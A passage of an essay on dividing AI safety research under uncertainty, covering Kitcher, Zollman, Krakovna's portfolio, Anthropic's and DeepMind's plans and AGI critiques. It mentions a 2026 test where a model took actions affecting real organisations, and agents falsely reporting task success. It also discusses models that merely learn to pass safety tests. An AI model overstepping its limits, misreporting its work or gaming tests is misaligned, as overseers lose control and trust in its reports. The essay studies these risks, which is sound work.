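Suppose approaches A and B each need four people, and all ten researchers are on A. Each has a 6% chance of winning a prize. Someone who moved to B alone would have only a 4.7% chance, so nobody moves, even though two people who moved together would each have a 7.5% chance. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team. A funder can do the same by offering a grant for a group instead of waiting for individuals to apply.

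### Agreeing too early

A field that starts out well divided can still converge on the wrong answer. Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who learn from their own and their colleagues' experiments, and found that in some conditions the group was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results. A few unlucky results can persuade everyone to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

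Suppose a safety method works, but any single trial has a 30% chance of failing through bad luck. If the whole field follows the first trial, there is a 30% chance that it will abandon a good method. If three teams finish their own trials before hearing the others' results, and the field gives up only when all three fail, the chance of abandoning it falls to 2.7%. But the field spends longer testing methods that don't work. Zollman likewise found a trade-off between a group's reliability and its speed.

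Philosophers often illustrate this danger with research on stomach ulcers. In the mid-twentieth century, medical researchers largely gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers and concentrated on stomach acid. They took bacteria seriously again only in the 1980s, and bacteria turned out to cause a large share of ulcers.

Researchers should still talk to each other. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports that the benefit of less communication disappears under many other settings of the same kind of model, and a research leader seldom knows which settings match the real field. Secrecy is also harmful in safety research, because other developers need to hear quickly about a dangerous fault.

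A more dependable lesson is that groups do better if they keep several solutions under consideration before agreeing on one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many different ways of improving teamwork keep solutions diverse for a time. The diversity has to end, because a field that never agrees cannot act on what it has learned. The field has much less time to explore rival approaches if strong AI may arrive in two years than if it is twenty years away.

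### What should one newcomer do?

In the earlier budget example, early, middle and late arrival had weights (probability times leverage) of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose returns are logarithmic, other people already spend 70 units of effort on early arrival and 10 each on middle and late arrival, and a newcomer has 10 units to add.

With the newcomer, the field will have 100 units. The best division would be 46 for early arrival, 31 for middle and 23 for late. Early arrival already has far more than that, so the newcomer should give it nothing. The newcomer should add about 7 units to middle arrival and 3 to late arrival, which brings their totals to the ratio of their weights, 4 to 3.

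| Newcomer's choice | Early | Middle | Late | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the gaps | 0 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 0.291 |
| Work only on middle arrival | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.277 |
| Use the ideal shares for a whole field | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.208 |
| Copy the field's present shares | 7.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.137 |
| Work only on early arrival | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.080 |

The newcomer agrees that early arrival is the most important scenario, yet working on it would do the least good.

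A gap may exist for a good reason. Perhaps the others put 78% of their effort into early arrival because they know something the newcomer doesn't. Filling the gaps does 17% less good than copying the others if their priorities are right, but more than twice as much good if the newcomer's weights are right. So filling the gaps is the better choice if the newcomer's weights have more than about a one-in-eight chance of being right. It is still worth asking people who left a neglected subject why they left.

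Newcomers can also overfill a gap. If ten of them read the same figures and each adds 7 units to middle arrival and 3 to late arrival, middle arrival will have 81 units, although its best share of the new total is 58 units. Early arrival, which seemed overcrowded, will then have too little. Researchers can avoid this by announcing their plans, and a funder who sees everyone's applications can avoid it more easily.

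### Skill and conviction

If the newcomer works only on middle arrival, they do 5% less good than if they divide their 10 units perfectly. Specialising would therefore be better if concentrating on one subject made them even 7% more productive. Most people gain much more than that from knowing a subject well, so an individual should normally specialise and leave the hedging to the field.

Skill can also outweigh the gaps. The newcomer would have to be about four times as productive working on early arrival as on middle arrival to do as much good. That is a large difference, but someone who has spent years studying the inner workings of language models might be that much more productive continuing that work than starting again in economics or law.

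Conviction is harder to deal with. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and argues that a field sometimes needs people to pursue ideas they themselves think inferior. But few people would happily spend ten years on an idea they expect to fail, so it is easier to recruit someone who believes in it, as du Toit believed in continental drift. Ana, for example, might study how to control machines that work on very different principles from today's, because she thinks only such machines could reach human level. Ben and Chen would have less reason to take up that work.

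Researchers who believe in a bad idea may pursue it for too long, particularly if they talk only to each other. One safeguard is to keep their forecasts separate from their choice of project. A researcher can devote her career to an unfamiliar kind of machine and still give a funder an honest estimate of how likely anyone is to build one.

A specialist also takes a personal risk that the field does not. If AI arrives early, someone who prepared for late arrival may have little to show for a decade's work, even though it made sense for someone in the field to prepare for that case. Funders can reduce this risk by offering long contracts and by judging work on its quality rather than on whether its scenario came true.

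### How organisations have planned

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, called for different teams to work under different assumptions, so that at least some of the assumptions would turn out to be right. These concerned how closely future AI would resemble present systems, whether it would be a single system or a set of separately trained parts, and whether people should write down its goals or let it learn them from data. Krakovna judged a line of research partly by whether it covered a reasonable assumption that nobody else was exploring. For that reason, she defended the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which relied on a combination of assumptions no other group shared.

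MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research in 2024, so it now does less to fill that gap. Krakovna's article did not mention language models, which became the main subject of safety research within a few years. A portfolio can cover only the possibilities that somebody has thought of. But one item on her list, learning goals from human feedback, became a standard way to train those models, so the variety was still useful.

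Krakovna was writing about a whole field. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applies the idea to one company, with three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe:

| Scenario | What is true | Anthropic's main task |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses; deal with misuse and social disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough research can prevent it | Find safe training methods and spread them |
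| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and raise the alarm |

Anthropic aimed most of its work at the intermediate scenario, where it thought research would make the most difference, but it also wanted results that would help in the other two. Better safety tests, for example, could show that a system is safe in the optimistic scenario and that nobody can make it safe in the pessimistic one. The scenarios are hard to distinguish because a system that behaves well in every test might be safe or might only have learned to pass. Anthropic made what it called a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing, partly because it might tell these two cases apart.

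Anthropic has left the 2023 text in place, but its position has changed. It wrote then that it did not want to speed up AI progress, that it had kept the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that existing systems posed no imminent concern. By 2026 its own development was accelerating, and it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is a narrower plan for the first systems that match human experts in some important fields. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model by existing methods, then use several methods to check it for bad goals. If they find warning signs, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They continue to monitor the model after release.

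The plan assumes that existing methods can produce a well-behaved model but won't always do so, and that tests can catch the failures. It also assumes that nobody will understand the problem well enough in time to avoid trial and error. Anthropic says the plan mainly targets the intermediate scenario, though failed attempts could also be evidence for a harder one.

Tests that share a blind spot add little to each other, just like studies that share a false assumption. Even when the tests are independent, repeatedly retraining and retesting a model is dangerous. If six independent tests each miss half of all badly behaved models, one bad model in 64 passes them all. If every retrained model were also bad, the chance that at least one of 20 would pass is 27%. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and expects the plan to become unreliable for systems that reason much better than people.

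In 2025 Anthropic could write that no developer had yet failed badly at alignment. The incidents of 2026, including the test in which Mythos 5 took actions that affected real organisations, make that claim harder to defend. The plan expects failures and is meant to catch them, so these incidents do not refute it, but they raise doubts about how reliably it will do so.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan and state four assumptions behind it:

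- Nothing fundamental limits present methods to human-level ability, so people will need AI to help them supervise AI.
- Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so safety methods must be easy to add to present systems at short notice.
- AI that automates research could speed up its own development, so AI may also have to do more of the safety research.
- Abilities will not jump suddenly without a large increase in computing power or research effort, so developers can test their methods as they go.

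The last assumption requires only that each new system be a moderate step beyond the one before, so progress could still be fast. If the assumption is wrong, a method that worked on one system could fail without warning on the next.

DeepMind said it expected the approach to evolve. Two of its assumptions look stronger now than they did then. Demis Hassabis's latest forecast puts AGI before or very close to 2030. And if METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, the feedback described in the third assumption has begun.

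Krakovna also contributed to the DeepMind plan, although it commits to one set of assumptions instead of covering many. These are compatible because a company with access to the newest models is well placed to study them, and others can cover what it leaves out. Shah and colleagues set aside new risks from superintelligence and harms that arise from interactions among many people and AI systems. *Putting up Bumpers* gives up on a deep theory of alignment in the short term. Universities and independent funders should look first at gaps like these, since both companies are concentrating on methods for systems much like today's.

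### Should AGI organise research at all?

Planning around the date of AGI may be a mistake. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term makes researchers appear to share a goal when they do not. One of their examples is OpenAI's public definition of AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to reports in late 2024, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

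Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that vague goals make for bad science, because any experimental result can be read as supporting them. Money and fashion can also lead a field to adopt a goal without good reason. Industry once invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, while most of the field neglected neural networks for decades. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals, distributing computing power more evenly between approaches, and giving more disciplines and communities a say in choosing the goals.

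Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a better definition of AGI might help, but they think people want AGI as a goal mainly because it unites the field, and that uniting the field in this way conflicts with having many goals. They also doubt that a careful definition can remove the hype attached to the word.

This is a strong objection to making AGI the purpose of AI research, but a weaker one to preparing for AGI, because people can prepare for something they don't want. A planner can answer much of the objection by replacing "AGI" with a particular ability, such as completing a month-long software project unaided, and by saying what would count as a result. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also allow that a shared goal may be crucial when people must act together, as with climate change. Someone who accepts Chen's 27% chance of disaster could argue that AI safety is such a case.

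Variety can also lower a field's chance of success. Suppose approaches A and B each need 12 people to reach their full chance of success, and both follow Kitcher's slow-starting curve. Ten people on A have a 56% chance of success. Splitting them six on A and four on B gives only a 35% chance that at least one approach works. In such a field, a funder who supports every approach may end up with teams that are all too small. Anthropic's plan has the same weakness, because it needs about half a dozen tests that each receive serious engineering effort, and a dozen half-finished tests would not be a substitute.

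A funder should support only as many approaches as it can staff properly and leave the rest to others. Adding variety to its portfolio is not a sufficient reason to fund a project, since almost any proposal would do that.

### Agreeing on actions without agreeing on reasons

Some projects don't require people to agree about AGI. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do but not on why. The paper recommends such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. One of its examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

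Stix and Maas want to help people who worry about present-day AI cooperate with people who worry about its distant future. They warn that governments may treat a divided community as a set of rival interest groups. By contrast, the scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed closely on their policy goals, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those defences. Stix and Maas suggest similar cooperation on military AI, disinformation, and rules for publishing research that others could misuse.

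Ana, Ben and Chen could all support an independent laboratory that gives every major AI agent the same jobs, some of them impossible, and publishes how often each agent falsely reports success. Ana would support it because companies already rely on such agents. Ben expects AI to turn out well because engineers find and fix faults, and the laboratory's results would help them. Chen sees false reports as an early form of the deception that could lead to a loss of control.

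Suppose the laboratory costs $10 million, and all three agree that it would bring $9 million of benefit to present users. It would also remove 0.001% of the risk of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The total benefit is $10.5 million by Ana's estimate of the risk, $10.8 million by Ben's, and $36 million by Chen's. All three should approve, and they don't need to agree on a probability first.

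Stix and Maas point out that such an agreement can break down when circumstances change. If the benefit to present users fell to $5 million, Ana and Ben should withdraw, but Chen should continue. The three might also disagree about the results. If an agent lied in 2% of jobs, Ana might consider that good enough for office work, while Chen might want to stop the agent's release.

Stix and Maas describe two further dangers. An early agreement can cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy. People may also agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. The agreement on the laboratory should therefore specify the jobs, the budget and the publication date. Ana, Ben and Chen should also set a date, perhaps in two years, to decide whether to keep paying for it.
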